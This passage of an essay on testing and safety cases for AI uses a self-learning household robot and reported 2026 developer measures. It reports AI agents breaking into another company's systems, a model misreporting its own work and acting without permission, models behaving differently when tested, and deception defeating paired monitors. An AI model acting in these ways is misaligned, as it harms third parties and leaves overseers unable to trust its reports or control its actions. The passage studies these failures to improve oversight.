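A commenter on the Wang dialogue described a case in which launching an AI that might not be Friendly is safer than waiting to perfect it. Suppose Goertzel is a month from launching an AI with an 80% chance of being Friendly. Yudkowsky has one with a 95% chance, which two more months of work would raise to 100%. If the first launch decides the outcome, Yudkowsky takes a 5% risk by launching now and a 20% risk by waiting, because Goertzel would launch first. His best option would be to persuade Goertzel to wait, and his second best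 would be to launch a machine that he knows he could improve.

### What a clean test record shows

The makers will want to test the robot however they bring it up or design it. If it completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, by the 3/*n* rule. One failure in those trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

The trials must be independent. A maker who runs 100 trials in each of ten kitchens has 1,000 results, but if failure depends entirely on the kitchen, these amount to only ten trials. If no failures occur in any of the ten kitchens, the maker can conclude, with the same confidence, only that fewer than about 26% of kitchens cause failures.

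Test results also apply only while the robot and its surroundings stay the same, but a self-organising robot changes. If it reorganises its skills every night, its makers have to test the new version before morning. At ten minutes a trial, 1,000 trials take 167 hours, so they would need 21 test robots working eight hours a night for each household robot. The 5% chance of passing a version that is too dangerous also recurs every night. To be 95% confident about all 365 versions in a year together, they would need about 3,000 trials a night without a failure.

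Testing in simulation would be cheaper, but it would only show how the robot behaves in a simulated kitchen. The makers could instead install new skills once a quarter, after testing them, and let the robot learn only facts in between. That would help, though Shao and colleagues' coding agent began to accept many more harmful requests after gaining only a memory of its past work. A small set of tests after each change can confirm that old faults have not returned, but it can't establish a useful limit on new ones.

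Test results can also mislead if the robot recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves carefully near a doll that stands in for a child but differently near a real child, even 1,000 trials with the doll cannot show how it will behave at home.

Small risks add up over the steps of a long task, as they do over many rewrites. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, in which staff saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. The original tests may have been accurate about short tasks without covering the long tasks people were using the model for.

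### Safety cases and practice in 2026

Engineers in dangerous industries seldom rely on a test record alone. They write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the household robot could combine a proof about its governor, measurements of kitchen floors and results from trial homes. It would also need an argument that this evidence still applies after the robot learns something new.

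On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for something similar during training. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

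卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training AI. Under the guidelines, a colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically. Developers must also track whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. OpenAI was still introducing these measures, so they are evidence of its intentions but not of how well the measures work.

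OpenAI had already stopped once when it was unsure, much as Bieger and colleagues advise. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI then paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. It held back its largest planned run while it tested smaller ones.

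In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its leading model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model again, an option parents don't have with a child. The episode is good evidence that internal tests can catch a bad model before release, and evidence against assuming that each version will behave at least as well as the last.

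By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolation. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors what the models do, because the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolation alone was not enough. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss only one in 10,000, but a model that is good at deception might defeat both at once.

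OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss most of what a robot learns by handling objects. The same report says that Anthropic, a rival developer, delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident.

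These measures suit a developer that can freeze a version, test it for weeks and decide not to release it. The household robot does most of its learning after its last review at the factory. If its makers discover a fault two years later, a million robots will each have learned from different experiences, and there will be no single version to withdraw. The makers could restore the factory version on every robot, but that would erase what each had learned about its household, such as which child is allergic to nuts.
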